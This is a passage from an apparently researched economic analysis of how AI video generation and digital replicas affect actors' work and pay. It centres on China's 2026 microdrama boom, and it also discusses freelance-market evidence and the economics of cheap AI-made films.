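Sound film fits only part of Rosen's argument. One recording replaced thousands of live performances, but audiences didn't choose a film because they preferred its orchestra to the pianist at their local cinema. The recorded players didn't have the following to demand a star's fee.

### Copying a known performer

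Television removed one limit on how much work a performer can do, and a digital replica, a software copy of a real performer, removes another. Film and television already let a star's performance reach almost everyone who wants to see it, but the star's time is still limited because filming a part takes weeks and nobody can be on two sets at once.

That shortage of time has protected other actors. Suppose a star earns $250,000 a week, and a small drama needs its lead for four weeks. The star's name would add $60,000 to the drama's earnings, far less than the $1 million the star would give up, so a less famous actor gets the part. If a replica could play the part and the star needed only one day, worth $50,000, to approve the result, a fee of $55,000 would suit both the star and the producer, leaving aside the cost of the software. The less famous actor would lose a leading part that no star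 would previously have wanted.

In Koenig's model each entertainer works in only one theatre, so the second-best actor gets the second-biggest stage. Replicas would remove that limit and could take more work from the middle of the profession than television did. Early television had to film locally, which gave dozens of cities their own stars. Replicas are more like videotape, which ended local stardom, because the performer doesn't need to be anywhere in particular.

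Automated dubbing is the closest match to the television signal. The actors who would have recorded the foreign version are like entertainers in a town that received a signal but had no station, because they face the new competition without getting a chance at the new work.

Several things could weaken the comparison. Stars might gain little if only one or two companies can make a convincing replica or distribute the result, just as they gained little in towns with a single station. Their gains would also depend on the terms of the likeness licence, the contract that lets a producer generate performances from a person's face or voice. Viewers might tire of seeing the same face in everything, which would give stars a reason to refuse most offers.

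A replica can reproduce an actor's face and voice while software or another performer supplies the acting. If Rosen is right that audiences pay for better performances, the replica is worth a star's fee only when the acting is as good as the star's. But the face and name may be enough if Adler is right that audiences pay largely for someone they already know. Less famous actors would then be at greater risk, because a replica could displace them without acting any better than they do.

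### When there is no star to pay

A synthetic performer generated without copying anyone in particular earns no wage, so two of Koenig's four predictions, that top pay will grow and that the gap among the best paid will widen, have no human performer to apply to. The other two, that middle-paid work will shrink and that people will leave the profession, could still hold whether the competitor is a famous comedian or a generated face. Job losses in microdramas are an early test of these two predictions.

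When a generated character replaces a star, the money the star would have earned goes to others. If the character becomes famous and only one company owns it, that company can charge for it much as a star would. If any producer can generate a character that viewers like just as well, nobody can charge much for one. The saving then goes to producers at first and probably to viewers later, through cheaper or more plentiful programmes. Koenig expects superstar effects only where talent is hard to replace, and an easily generated character is easy to replace.

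Human stars could still benefit indirectly from synthetic performers. A producer who replaces supporting actors with them might spend some of the savings on a well-known lead.

For those actors, the cinema musicians are a better guide than the television stars. Sound film created work for projectionists and songwriters, and generated performances may create work for writers, editors and software operators. But a cinema pianist couldn't simply become a projectionist, and an actor who loses a supporting part would likewise need different skills, and someone willing to hire them, to get one of the new jobs.

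## When a generated performer takes the job

Chinese microdramas in 2026 are the clearest case so far of generated performers taking work from actors. The industry had been hiring unknowns in large numbers. In 2025 crews shot 4,016 microdramas in Hengdian, a town in eastern China with a vast complex of film sets, and on an average day more than 70 were filming there at once, according to Xinmin Weekly's *AI“入侵”短剧，横店准备好了吗？* (2026). (The Chinese title asks whether Hengdian is ready for AI's "invasion" of short dramas.)

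In February 2026 ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, released Seedance 2.0, a model that generates lifelike video from written instructions. The China Netcasting Services Association, an industry body, counted about 128,000 new microdramas in the first three months of the year. About 122,000 of them, or 95%, were AI productions.

The 95% mostly reflects how many AI dramas there were, and doesn't mean that actors lost 95% of their work. Global Times' *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (2026) reports that 490,000 microdramas came out in the first nine months of 2026, about 15 times as many as in all of 2025. That puts the 2025 total at about 33,000, or roughly 8,000 a quarter. About 6,000 titles in early 2026 were not AI productions, about 25% below the 2025 rate, though producers had probably filmed many of them before February. Over the full nine months the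 AI share was "more than 90 percent", so there could have been up to 49,000 other titles, more than in the whole of 2025.

Some of the AI titles were cartoons, which don't need actors on camera. On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, more than half of the AI microdramas since March simulated real people, according to McCarthy and Jiang's CNN report from Hengdian, *Quiet on set. How AI transformed China’s microdrama scene*.

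### Fewer days at lower pay

The number of crews filming gives a better idea of the lost work than title counts. A studio base in Xi'an usually had seven or eight crews filming at once in the busy periods of 2025. It had two in March 2026, according to Ma's *China's Mini-Drama Film Bases Feel Pressure as Producers Pivot to AI*. Xinmin Weekly's reporter returned to Hengdian that summer and found far fewer crews than a year earlier, and perhaps fewer than in 2023, when the boom was starting. Wang Jingyi, a producer whose company once started more than ten dramas in a month, had none in May.

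Several actors have described their own bookings. One of them, Zhang Xiaolei, specialised in domineering billionaires and now sells chillies from a greenhouse, according to Barmack, in *Will Audiences Watch AI Actors?*

| Actor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Xiaolei | About 200 microdramas in two years | One booking in 2026 by August |
| Xu Peng | Nearly ten dramas from July 2025 to January 2026 | A few offers since March, which he turned down |
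| Junlin | 25 days' filming a month in spring 2026 | Seven days in June |
| Liu Yuzhan | Four new roles a month | Delivers food to supplement his acting income |

Reporters look for striking cases, so the typical actor probably lost less than Zhang did. Junlin's diary also shows that the work continued for some people in March.

Pay also fell. In late 2023 a leading actor in a microdrama typically earned 1,000 to 2,000 yuan a day (one yuan is about 15 US cents). Rates then climbed as producers competed for popular actors, and one expensive production in 2025 paid its lead 70,000 yuan a day. Most actors never earned that much. Cheng Qiao, who played leading and supporting roles in Hengdian, made 800 to 1,500 yuan a day and over 10,000 yuan in a good month, according to Caixin's *How AI Took Over China’s Micro-Drama Industry in 90 Days* (2026).

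By the summer of 2026, producers were offering 300 yuan a day for lead roles that had once paid thousands. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that by July leading actors' pay had fallen by more than 50%, mid-tier actors' by more than 80% on average, and extras' to less than 100 yuan a day. Chen (2026) repeats CCTV's figures in *Out-of-work Chinese actors turn to theme parks as immersive characters* but does not explain how the broadcaster calculated them.

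Fewer working days and lower day rates compound each other. An actor who worked 25 days a month at 1,000 yuan a day earned 25,000 yuan. Seven days at half that rate bring in 3,500 yuan, 86% less.

### What the producer saves

Wu Qiang, the head of a production company in Xi'an, told Ma that an 80-episode series used to cost more than 400,000 yuan, including more than 300,000 for actors' pay, while an AI version cost just over 100,000. *Micro-dramas reshape China's film economy* (Zhao, 2026) reports similar figures from Fang Liqi, who produces microdramas in Jiangxi province. Other estimates, including those in *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses* (Tang, 2026), put the cost of each kind of series higher or much lower.

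| Estimate | Live action, yuan | AI, yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Wu, in Ma: 80 episodes | Over 400,000 | Just over 100,000 |
| Fang, in Zhao: a modern drama | 300,000 to 400,000 | Just over 100,000 |
| Tang: 60 episodes | 500,000 to 600,000 | As little as 200,000 |
| A production firm, in McCarthy and Jiang: 120 minutes | Over 150,000 for a cheap shoot | About 15,000 |

The estimates vary partly because of what the producer is making. Fang estimated that an AI costume drama costs 200,000 to 300,000 yuan, two or three times as much as a modern one. Timing probably also explains some of the variation, because AI production prices fell quickly during the year and the lowest estimate is from August.

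On Wu's figures, actors couldn't have kept the work by accepting lower pay. Without the cast, his live-action series still cost about 100,000 yuan, the same as the whole AI version, so the actors would have had to work for free just to match it. Live action would be far more expensive than a 15,000-yuan AI drama even with an unpaid cast. Live action can therefore survive only if it brings in more money, from a larger audience or a subsidy.

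### Which parts went first

Producers first replaced mid-budget dramas with AI versions in large numbers, according to Xinmin Weekly. The most expensive dramas have a star viewers look for. One company told the magazine that it still made about five live-action dramas a month, with top actors only, at 1 million to 1.5 million yuan each, and used the profits to support its AI projects.

Middle-paid work also shrank for American entertainers when television arrived, but local television stars gained, whereas most leading actors in microdramas lost money. Generated video gives the larger audience to a character who doesn't need to be paid, so only actors with their own following keep their bargaining power. Junlin, a 24-year-old actor who spoke to CNN, thinks newcomers like her are the most exposed. She thinks AI could replace her, though she doesn't believe it can replace human actors in general.

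AI does well with fantasy, time travel and suspense, where live action needs costly effects, and many scripts come from web novels full of such scenes. Extras are also easy to replace because viewers barely look at them.

In more expensive productions, software tends to take over parts of a job. In the trade newspaper China Film News, Xu and Xu (2026) report that it is used to stand in for actors, add shots after filming has ended and shorten shoots for adverts. Each use saves the producer some paid days, but the actor keeps the part. Microdramas went further because a producer could generate the whole programme, including the cast, the sets and the camera work.

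### Whether viewers accept generated actors

"Digital human" dramas, whose generated characters look like real people, made up 38% of China's 100 most popular "manju", or comic-style dramas, in January 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, according to ECNS's *AI-generated 'digital human' dramas gain traction in China* (2026). Barmack mistakenly applies this much-quoted figure to short-form shows in general. Comic-style dramas already had little need for actors on camera, so the rise mostly shows realistic characters replacing drawn ones. It also came before Seedance 2.0. Still, it shows that viewers were already happy to watch lifelike generated people.

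Viewers watched many more AI microdramas after February. Xinhua's *AI Redefines China's Booming Micro Drama Industry* (2026) reports that a drama about a feng shui master had over 100 million views on Douyin within 12 hours in March, and that one viewer wrote that they hadn't realised at first that it was AI. In the first half of the year, 220,000 new AI microdramas on Douyin drew 500 billion views. That is an average of about 2.3 million views each, but if every episode counts as a view, a 100-episode drama would reach that number with only 23,000 people watching it to the end.

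Even some actors who have lost work watch AI dramas. Oksana, 26, had back-to-back bookings in China until this year. She told Australia's ABC that she was "obsessed" with the dramas and fell asleep listening to them (ChinaTechNews, *AI micro dramas turn China's entertainment industry on its head*, 2026).

There is also evidence that viewers still value human actors. AI dramas made up nearly 30% of microdrama viewing over the Lunar New Year holiday, according to figures in GMT8 Press, although they were 95% of that quarter's new titles. This comparison is biased against AI dramas, because people also watch older titles and the holiday came only days after Seedance's release. Stronger evidence is that live-action dramas were still in the top ten on Hongguo, the leading microdrama app, in the summer. Hongguo now labels AI and live-action dramas separately so that viewers can choose between them.

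Some of the AI dramas were also poor. Wang Jingyi, the producer with no shoots in May, spent part of the month checking two of them. She wanted to pause every second to ask for changes, because characters' faces kept shifting and someone standing close by could be far away a moment later. At another company, nearly 70% of the AI dramas made in March and April failed the review required before release. Some were too violent, and in others the hero's face turned into a celebrity's halfway through.

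However, an AI drama that costs a quarter as much as a live-action one needs only a quarter of the income to break even, so it doesn't have to be as popular. Its audience is also easy to satisfy because most viewers don't pay. Free microdramas made up about two-thirds of the market in 2025. Someone who would feel cheated by a generated cast in a cinema may not mind one in a free serial. The Chinese evidence is therefore a weak guide to what viewers would accept in a film or a prestige television series.

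### The Hongguo guarantees

Hongguo, which like Seedance belongs to ByteDance, also changed how it paid producers in February. It had been paying them guarantees, minimum sums that they received however few people watched. According to Fang, some platforms guaranteed 300,000 to 500,000 yuan or more for an approved project before 2026. This was enough to cover a typical live-action drama, and some companies took the money and paid others less to do the filming. Many of those companies closed early in 2026.

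In early March, reports spread online that Hongguo had suspended live-action projects in bulk and stopped offering guarantees. A vice-president of Douyin's parent group replied that it was adjusting the system and would keep investing in live action. Hongguo's editor-in-chief, Le Li, said on 13 March that its spending on live action had not fallen because of AI. He blamed policy changes made before the Lunar New Year, in mid-February, without a finished replacement plan, according to Tiger Brokers' *AI Simulated Human Dramas on the Brink of Explosion*.

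So within a few weeks, producers lost their guaranteed income and gained a cheap alternative. Together, these changes could push producers from live action to AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a live-action drama costs 400,000 yuan, an AI one costs 100,000, and each earns 150,000 from viewers. If Hongguo guarantees 450,000 for live action, both kinds make a profit of 50,000. Without the guarantee, live action loses 250,000 and the producer switches to AI. If AI weren't available either, the producer would film something cheaper or nothing at all.

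Some companies have switched from planned live-action work to AI productions. Xu Peng's company had told him to expect two more dramas after the holiday. When he asked about them, he learned that it had dropped most of its live-action projects and was turning several of the scripts into AI productions, according to Xinmin Weekly. Wang Benzhi, a production manager, never started his new job because his employer had stopped filming and moved entirely to AI.

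It is harder to say what would have happened if Hongguo had kept its guarantees, because every Chinese film hub got Seedance at once. Koenig could compare American towns that had a television station with towns that had to wait for one. Le Li's denial is also hard to check. ByteDance presumably knew what its own model could do before anyone else, and may have expected to need fewer live-action dramas.

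The actor Yin Jiaxuan, who now works mostly at tourist attractions, doesn't blame AI alone. He told Jiang (2026), in *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions*, that investment had fallen across film and television and that platforms' policies had changed. The comparison year also matters, because the guarantees had helped push 2025 to a record. Some of those jobs would probably have gone even without Seedance.

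### A partial recovery

Hongguo later put money back into live action, which is a rough test of the two explanations. If AI were the whole cause, more money for live action should have made little difference. Wang Jingyi's work did pick up in June, after Hongguo launched a "thousand-drama plan". Shen, reporting for the news site Jiemian, puts Hongguo's 2026 budget for live-action guarantees at more than 1.5 billion yuan, with the average guarantee about 60% higher than the year before. At 300,000 yuan per drama, that budget would pay for 5,000 dramas, more than Hengdian made in 2025.

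Pay didn't recover in the same way. Under the plan, Hongguo guarantees around 300,000 yuan for a live-action drama and 100,000 for an AI one. A producer can make an AI drama for far less than 100,000 yuan and keep the rest, so a live-action drama has to be very cheap to be worth making. Wu's company used to spend more than 300,000 yuan on actors. Yang, an actress who moved into producing in March after months without a speaking part, told Tang that her company sets aside 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for the entire cast, or 200 to 400 yuan a day each for ten people on a five-day shoot.

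Other accounts suggest that the recovery left out many actors. Junlin worked only seven days in June, the month when Wang Jingyi's business improved. In September Dai Zongqi, a 33-year-old actress signed to a major Hengdian company, hadn't had a job for weeks and was thinking of leaving the industry. In November Yin was still getting fewer chances to film.

AI is probably the main reason the work hasn't returned on its old terms, while the loss of the guarantees helps explain why it collapsed so suddenly. The guarantees came back, but AI is now a much cheaper way to make a drama.

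Several producers expect human actors to last. Yang thinks the industry will follow the path of Chinese web films in the 2010s, when the many cheap, formulaic titles led platforms to raise their standards. Fang's company made more than 120 microdramas in Jiangxi in 2025 and planned about 200 for 2026, although it was also developing AI dramas. Wei Qintao, who manages quality at Hongguo, called live action "still our basic market", but said mid-level actors faced uncertainty, as did make-up, lighting and camera workers.

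These people have an interest in sounding hopeful, since Hongguo needs producers' goodwill and Yang and Fang still film for a living. But China's broadcasting regulator did promise in November to support live action and to regulate AI productions more strictly. Actors in a country whose government has less influence over streaming platforms couldn't count on similar help.

### What the displaced actors did next

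Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the people who lost work. In the Peking University report *2025年中国微短剧产业格局与就业发展报告*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the microdrama industry directly employed about 690,000 people in 2025. The industry association's earlier estimate was 219,000. Both estimates include crews as well as actors.

The Peking University team also estimates that these people worked a total of 36.85 million days, or about 53 days each. Most must therefore have had another source of income, and many could go back to it. Xu Peng returned to selling vegetables at country markets around his home town, which he had done before to spare his elderly grandfather the work. He still hopes to make a microdrama of his own.

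Others found different performing work. Luo Xinyuan, who is 21, came to Hengdian to film short dramas and now plays a martial-arts heroine for visitors to the studio's theme park. She works nearly 13 hours a day in summer, but says she no longer worries constantly about the next job. Tourist attractions have money to spend on performers. Takings at one martial-arts park in Henan province rose from about 80 million yuan in 2022 to 1.27 billion in 2025.

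This could have been predicted from Koenig's finding that immersive shows suffered least from television, because a video can't talk back to a visitor. The parks can't hire everybody, though, and trained actors are now better placed to get roles that used to go mostly to amateurs who posed for photographs in costume. Beginners may therefore lose out on these roles too.

AI production also creates jobs. Online groups that used to advertise acting roles filled with notices for AI editors, designers and screenwriters. One new job is "card-puller", someone who generates a clip repeatedly until a usable version appears. An actor who knows how a scene should play might be good at choosing between versions, but the work isn't acting, and fees for it have also fallen sharply. Some actors have moved behind the camera, including Yu Shutian, who has begun to direct and is learning to use AI tools. A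 few license their faces to AI producers, sometimes for only 500 yuan a year.

### The evidence outside China

The British and American evidence is much less direct. Producers had asked some of the Glasgow respondents for material to make a replica, but this doesn't show that those respondents lost work. Voice work looks more exposed than screen acting, because the client needs only a sound file and often hires one person for one short task. Audio was also among the better-paid kinds of work in the survey, so cheap synthetic voices could hurt established performers as well as beginners.

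The closest measurements of lost work come from websites where clients hire freelancers by the job. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of these sites. Most use the same method as Koenig, comparing kinds of work that a new tool can do with kinds that it can't, before and after its release. The studies cover writers, translators, designers and programmers rather than performers.

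The results vary a good deal in size:

- After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the writing jobs most open to automation got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less, according to Hui and colleagues.
- Demirci and colleagues found that advertisements for writing jobs fell by 30% compared with manual work. The jobs that remained were more complex and paid more.
- Teutloff and colleagues studied about 3 million advertisements and found that demand for writing and translation was 20% to 50% below its expected trend, with short jobs hit hardest.

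A client who stops advertising small jobs may still hire freelancers they already know, which could explain why advertisements fell more than earnings. These studies cover the tools of 2022 and 2023, which were much weaker than those of 2026, so their figures are probably too low for today.

When Google Translate added new language pairs, routine translation jobs in those languages fell by 13% to 20%, but jobs that called for creative adaptation did not. Dubbing could split in the same way, with corporate videos and cheap serials going to software and films with demanding performances staying with actors. Chinese microdramas suggest, however, that a low budget matters as much as a simple script, because most producers of cheap drama can't afford to pay extra for a better performance.

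After a website that ran logo contests introduced an automatic logo generator, many of the weaker designers left, while the stronger ones carried on in the more complex contests. Background parts and small adverts resemble the simple logos because the client wants something adequate, not a particular artist. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for beginners also fell across the skills that complement AI, although demand for machine-learning specialists grew by 24%.

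Hiring on freelance sites changes faster than at most employers, so data from these sites may overstate the effect on the wider economy. The review reports that American companies that adopted AI cut hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while in Denmark the effects on jobs were below 1%. Union contracts and long-standing relationships with casting directors could slow the replacement of actors in British and American drama. They offer less protection in adverts, corporate videos and online narration, where much of the work falls outside union terms.

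Tilly Norwood, Hollywood's best-known synthetic performer, is poor evidence that such characters are replacing human actors. The character became famous in 2025, when its creator, the London company Particle6, said that talent agents were interested in signing it, and actors protested. But its debut was a short comedy sketch that Particle6 made itself, so no outside producer had chosen it over a human actor for that part.

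A Chinese AI character called Lili Ziren has gone further, playing Er Zhuang alongside human actors in *I Am Nobody*, a series from Tencent's animation and comics company, according to New Lines Magazine's *China's First AI Actor Makes Her Debut*. A human could have played that part. Still, this is one role for a famous character, while thousands of anonymous generated characters have taken roles in microdramas.

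### Why the small jobs matter

Extras in Jiangxi earn 100 to 300 yuan a day, so an actor who loses a day's work loses little money. But these jobs can lead to better ones. Zhou Tao, 38, ran a small shop near the converted cigarette factory and took a three-day job as a villager in a period drama because he had time to spare. By his fourth production he had lines. He went on to audition for larger parts and to recruit other extras, and at his busiest he made 8,000 to more than 10,000 yuan a month. He had no training and no agent, and he didn't have to move to a big city.

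A director who can generate the villagers saves Zhou's fee of a few hundred yuan but never finds out that he can act. The director would still need someone for the speaking part, and would probably look among actors with drama school training or previous credits. In Britain, the other ways to get experience are training, unpaid shows and living near London, all of which cost the actor money. The loss of entry jobs therefore does the most harm to people without family support, even if the number of good parts stays the same.

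No single producer has much reason to prevent this. A producer who hires beginners pays for their mistakes, while another may benefit from their experience five years later. When live action was the only way to make a drama, producers trained newcomers without meaning to, because they needed extras for street scenes.

Commercial work also matters because it pays for the rest of an actor's work. As in the earlier example of corporate role play, an actor who lost the paying jobs to software would also have to give up some plays. In the United States, a small loss of income can also mean losing health insurance. Someone who relies on background work at $231 a day to reach the threshold for the union's insurance could miss it by $4,000 after losing 18 days, and go without that cover for a year.

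The microdrama route was only a few years old, and the work was hard. Actors and crew described working days of 18 to 20 hours, and extras in Hengdian could earn as little as 10 yuan an hour. The boom also drew in people who might never have tried to act, just as the Dutch scheme for visual artists seems to have done. Some of those who left in 2026 would have left within a few years anyway, after failing to get bigger parts. But Zhuang Wenjie, who moved to Hengdian in the summer of 2025 and felt ready to audition for better roles by the following February, went home in April without finding out whether those roles would come.

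## When making a film or series becomes cheap

The software that took work from actors in Hengdian also lets people with no money, contacts or cast make a drama. Someone no casting director would hire can write themselves a part, generate the other characters and publish the drama within weeks. This is the best argument that automated performance widens access, and China has tested it on the largest scale.

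Film-makers used to need many other people's approval before they could make a film. KrASIA's *Inspired by viral hits, aspiring filmmakers are using AI* reports that an aspiring Chinese director generally had to graduate from one of two leading schools, win student prizes and then take a minor job on somebody else's production. Raising money was harder still. The director A Zhou said investors often won't discuss a project unless it has at least one famous person in the cast. Such a person can cost more than 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), over a quarter of the budget.

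That condition shuts out unknown actors as well as unknown directors. A film-maker who doesn't need investors doesn't need the star either.

### What a small producer needs

In 2025 a live-action microdrama took a week of preparation, three to five days of shooting and a crew of nearly 40, according to Caixin. An AI drama needs fewer than ten people. One five-person team made a 120-minute drama in roughly a week for about 15,000 yuan. Some animated dramas had teams of six in early 2026, and three months later one person did all the work.

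That person still has to do several kinds of work. Chen Kun used a different tool at each stage of making the fantasy series *Strange Mirror of Mountains and Seas*, which has had over 50 million views. ChatGPT wrote the screenplay, Midjourney produced still images, Kling turned the stills into video and Suno supplied the music, according to AFP's *Chinese microdrama creators turn to AI despite job loss concerns* (2025). People did only the editing and the voices.

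Cheap AI generation also lets small producers make scenes they could never have filmed. Wang Yushun, a microdrama director, asked a model to show a horse charging into a trench to rescue a general, and it generated the whole sequence, including the horse knocking down an enemy soldier (Resonate's *Are China's Viral AI Microdramas Helping or Hurting Film?*).

Generating the video accounts for over 95% of the cost of an AI drama, according to a director quoted by Caixin. But published budgets for the smallest films usually leave out the maker's own time, which can be worth far more than the software costs.

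### Newcomers who found an audience

The best-known example is *Zombie Scavenger*, a three-and-a-half-minute love story between a robot and a mannequin-like doll. Liu Ziyu, a 29-year-old technical school graduate from Yunnan who had driven trains and photographed weddings, made it alone in ten days. He spent 3,000 yuan, which NDTV reports went on software subscriptions and usage charges.

Caixin reported that the short film had nearly 3 million views on the video site Bilibili. Yan reports 60 million views worldwide in *China ex-train driver creates US$440 short film*, and KrASIA reports more than 100 million across all platforms. Liu received a job offer from a Hollywood-based film-maker, and a Chinese company bought the permanent worldwide film and television rights, according to City News Service's *Viral Chinese AI Animated Short Wins Hollywood Acclaim*.

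KrASIA describes several others. Meng Ke, who was born in 2004 and has no film training, made the short *Mold* in an internet café and won a directing prize at the Beijing International Film Festival. Phoenix Liu wrote *Seven Fleeting Days* after a boat hit her while she was diving. She and six colleagues turned it into a nearly 50-minute film in just over a month. Jintao Sun, who had studied lacquer painting, and Liu Yuqing, a student, made *The Tale of the Peony*, about a Tang dynasty poet damaged by rumour. They redid nearly all of its roughly 70 key images by hand and met only once during production.

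| Work | Length | Makers | Time | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Zombie Scavenger* | 3.5 minutes | 1 | 10 days | 3,000 yuan |
| *The Tale of the Peony* | 7 minutes | 2 | 6 months | 2,000 yuan |
| *Seven Fleeting Days* | Nearly 50 minutes | 7 | Just over a month | Unknown |
| A company's ordinary microdrama, in McCarthy and Jiang | 120 minutes | 5 | About a week | 15,000 yuan |

Caixin reports that graduates at larger AI drama companies earn about 5,000 yuan a month. If Sun and Liu Yuqing had each worked half-time at that rate, their labour would have been worth 30,000 yuan, 15 times what they spent.

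These are the winners, and the press rarely covers anyone else. Chang reports in *ByteDance AI films shake up Cannes* that an AI film event held during the 2026 Cannes festival chose 21 works from more than 1,000 entries. Wang Lei, the dean of a Chinese animation school, called the storytelling and editing in *Zombie Scavenger* "below average" for a graduate project, and expects interest in such films to fade as the surprise wears off. He may be right about the craft, but Liu Ziyu would have had little chance of getting onto a graduate film course, and millions of people watched his film.

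### Actors making their own work

There are few examples of actors doing the same. The clearest is Yu Shutian, the microdrama actress who has begun to direct. Fans had told her about a generated character that looked like her, and she thought it would be nearly impossible to prove it was a copy. She told McCarthy and Jiang that she would rather find a reasonable way to embrace AI than fight it. The newcomers in KrASIA's account include a painter, a student and a man who worked in real estate, but nobody known as an actor.

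Actors have a useful skill for this work, because they ask what their character is feeling or thinking in every line they play. When Phoenix Liu wrote that a character's "eyes turn toward the floor", her team had to decide whether he felt guilty or was only thinking.

An actor could also play the lead using their own voice or a digital replica of their face, taking a part that no producer would have offered them. Aiden, whose north-eastern accent kept him in small comic roles, could play Hamlet. He would also have no investors to satisfy, so he could follow his own taste, as Cowen and Tabarrok's model predicts for cheap art forms.

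He would still need time. In the earlier example, an actor with no corporate role-play work could do 154 hours of unpaid work a year. *Zombie Scavenger* took 100 hours if Liu Ziyu worked ten hours a day, which would fit within that limit. *The Tale of the Peony* took about 1,040 hours if its makers each worked 20 hours a week, which is nearly seven years of that actor's unpaid time. Cheap software therefore most helps people whose families can pay the rent while they learn to use it.

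Some actors already publish their own material. In the Glasgow survey, about 12% of respondents whose main occupation was performing had received some income from platforms where users upload their own videos or audio. The survey dates from early 2024, before the current video generators, so it provides a rough baseline for measuring any growth.

### More titles for the same viewers

Suppose viewers spend 1 million hours a month on microdramas, and ten hits account for 80% of that time. The number of titles then rises from 100 to 400, while total viewing time and the number of hits stay the same.

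| | 100 titles | 400 titles |
|---|---|---|
| Average hours per title | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Hours for each of the ten hits | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Hours for each other title | 2,222 | 513 |
| Share of titles that are hits | 10% | 2.5% |

Average viewing per title falls to a quarter of its previous level, because the same hours are spread across four times as many titles. Hits raise the average, so a typical title gets about 500 hours, a fifth of the average. If total viewing also doubled, the average would fall only by half, but a newcomer would still be much worse off than before.

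China's output has risen much faster than in this example. According to *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* (Xu, 2026), the broadcasting regulator counted nearly 550,000 new microdramas in the first ten months of 2026, or about 1,800 a day. That was close to 17 times the total for 2025. The regulator put the share made with AI above 94%, but Xu shows that an industry association's figures imply a share of at most 83%, probably because the two bodies classify cartoons differently.

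*AI短剧狂潮下的“内卷”真相，1000部AI漫剧仅1部爆款* (乐, 吕 and 陈, 2026), an investigation for the business newspaper Yicai, reports that roughly 220,000 AI dramas came out on Douyin in the first half of the year. Of these, 1,055 (0.47%) passed 100 million plays, and about 5.8% passed 10 million. An executive at Kunlun Tech, which makes AI dramas, gave Global Times a similar estimate of 0.5% for all microdramas over nine months.

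The 1,055 hits, fewer than one in 200 titles, must have had at least 105 billion of the 500 billion views on Douyin, or more than a fifth. Together with the other titles that passed 10 million plays, they had at least 43%. The remaining 94% of titles averaged at most about 1.4 million plays each.

Live-action dramas drew far more plays per title than AI dramas. Over the Lunar New Year holiday, AI dramas outnumbered them about 50 to 1, but live-action dramas drew 25 times as many plays in total. Xu calculates that this is about 1,250 times as many per title. An industry association put the AI share of "core plays" in the first quarter at 4%, but did not publish a definition of the term. GMT8 Press's estimate of the AI share of holiday viewing was much higher, at nearly 30%. All of these sources put the AI share of viewing far below the AI share of titles.

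A small producer's living from such an audience depends on how much each play earns. A film industry worker told Yicai that an ordinary drama used to earn 800 to 1,000 yuan per 10,000 plays and might now earn only 100. At that rate, the average AI drama on Douyin, with about 2.3 million plays, would earn 23,000 yuan. If it cost 15,000 yuan to make, that would leave 8,000 yuan for a five-person team, or 1,600 yuan each. But most dramas get fewer plays than the average, and one with 1 million would lose money.

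Huxiu's *AI短剧产能激增但回本率不足1.3%* (2026) puts the break-even point much higher, at 50 million plays, which fewer than 1.3% of the titles reached. At 100 yuan per 10,000 plays, 50 million plays would earn 500,000 yuan, so Huxiu must be allowing for bigger budgets, advertising or lower payments. The share of very cheap dramas that cover their costs is probably higher than 1.3%, though nobody seems to have measured it.

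### Advertising and the platforms

When anyone can make a drama, producers have to pay to attract viewers. Advertising accounts for about half the total cost of releasing a Chinese microdrama abroad, and on some platforms advertising takes 70% to 90% of the revenue. Huxiu reports that 80% to 90% of these overseas projects don't recover their costs.

If a drama costs 100,000 yuan to make and another 100,000 to advertise, and AI cuts the production cost to 20,000, the total falls by 40%, from 200,000 to 120,000 yuan. A newcomer with only 20,000 yuan could then make the drama but not advertise it. Software has also cut the cost of translating and dubbing a drama for overseas viewers to only 300 to 500 yuan. But in the first half of 2026, downloads of microdrama apps abroad grew by 79%, while viewers' payments in them grew by only 13%.

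Competition may also be pushing production costs back up. The film producer Chen Qi told Yicai that costs had risen from 1,000 yuan a minute to 3,000 or even 5,000. Yet Tan Chen, a 21-year-old student whose company makes AI dramas for clients, saw his fee fall from 1,000 yuan a minute to as little as 150. They were probably describing different products, since Tan's clients want something adequate and Chen Qi was talking about dramas that have to stand out. At 3,000 yuan a minute, a 100-minute AI drama costs 300,000 yuan, as much as many live-action dramas did in 2025.

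ByteDance earns money at almost every stage of the microdrama business. It owns the Fanqie library of web novels that producers adapt, the Seedance model that generates the video, the cloud service that runs the model, the Douyin and Hongguo apps that show the dramas, and the Ocean Engine system that sells the advertising. Xu cites an estimate that about 95% of microdrama producers use Seedance. If a producer spends 20,000 yuan on a drama, about 19,000 goes on generating video. If nobody watches it, the producer loses the money, but the company that sold the computing still gets paid. Xu therefore thinks a real limit on the number of dramas would hurt the sellers of AI models well before viewers noticed.

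Producers can use other models, including Kuaishou's Kling, and the companies compete for prize-winning film-makers. One company offered to pay a creator's flights, hotel and competition fees. ByteDance was less eager. The only film-maker in KrASIA's account to get a partnership with its video tool had to send a résumé and a project proposal, and thought the company wanted directors who had won prizes abroad. Newcomers may no longer need a film school's approval to make something, but they still depend on a few companies to get it seen. *Zombie Scavenger* attracted little notice in China until PJ Accetturo, a well-known AI film-maker in Hollywood, recommended it the day after its release.

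### What happened when recorded music became cheap

Music went through a similar change two decades earlier. Digital recording and online distribution made releases much cheaper, and the number of new music products tripled between 2000 and 2008. *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2016) examines how much listeners gained from the extra music.

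Their answer depends on how well record companies can predict success. In their model, a company estimates a recording's revenue as

y′ = y + ν

where y is what it will really earn and ν is the company's mistake. The company releases it if y′ is higher than the cost. If companies never made mistakes, lower costs would only add recordings that were less popular than all the existing ones. But if they are often wrong, some of the recordings they used to reject would have been hits.

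Suppose 300 artists want to make an album, 30 of the albums would be hits, and a company can afford to release 100. If it judges perfectly, it picks all 30 hits, and releasing the other 200 albums adds no more. If it can only guess, it picks about ten hits, and releasing the other 200 once production is cheap adds about 20 more. Real companies fall somewhere between the two. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that listeners gained nearly 20 times as much from the tripling of new music as they would have if companies had predicted hits perfectly.

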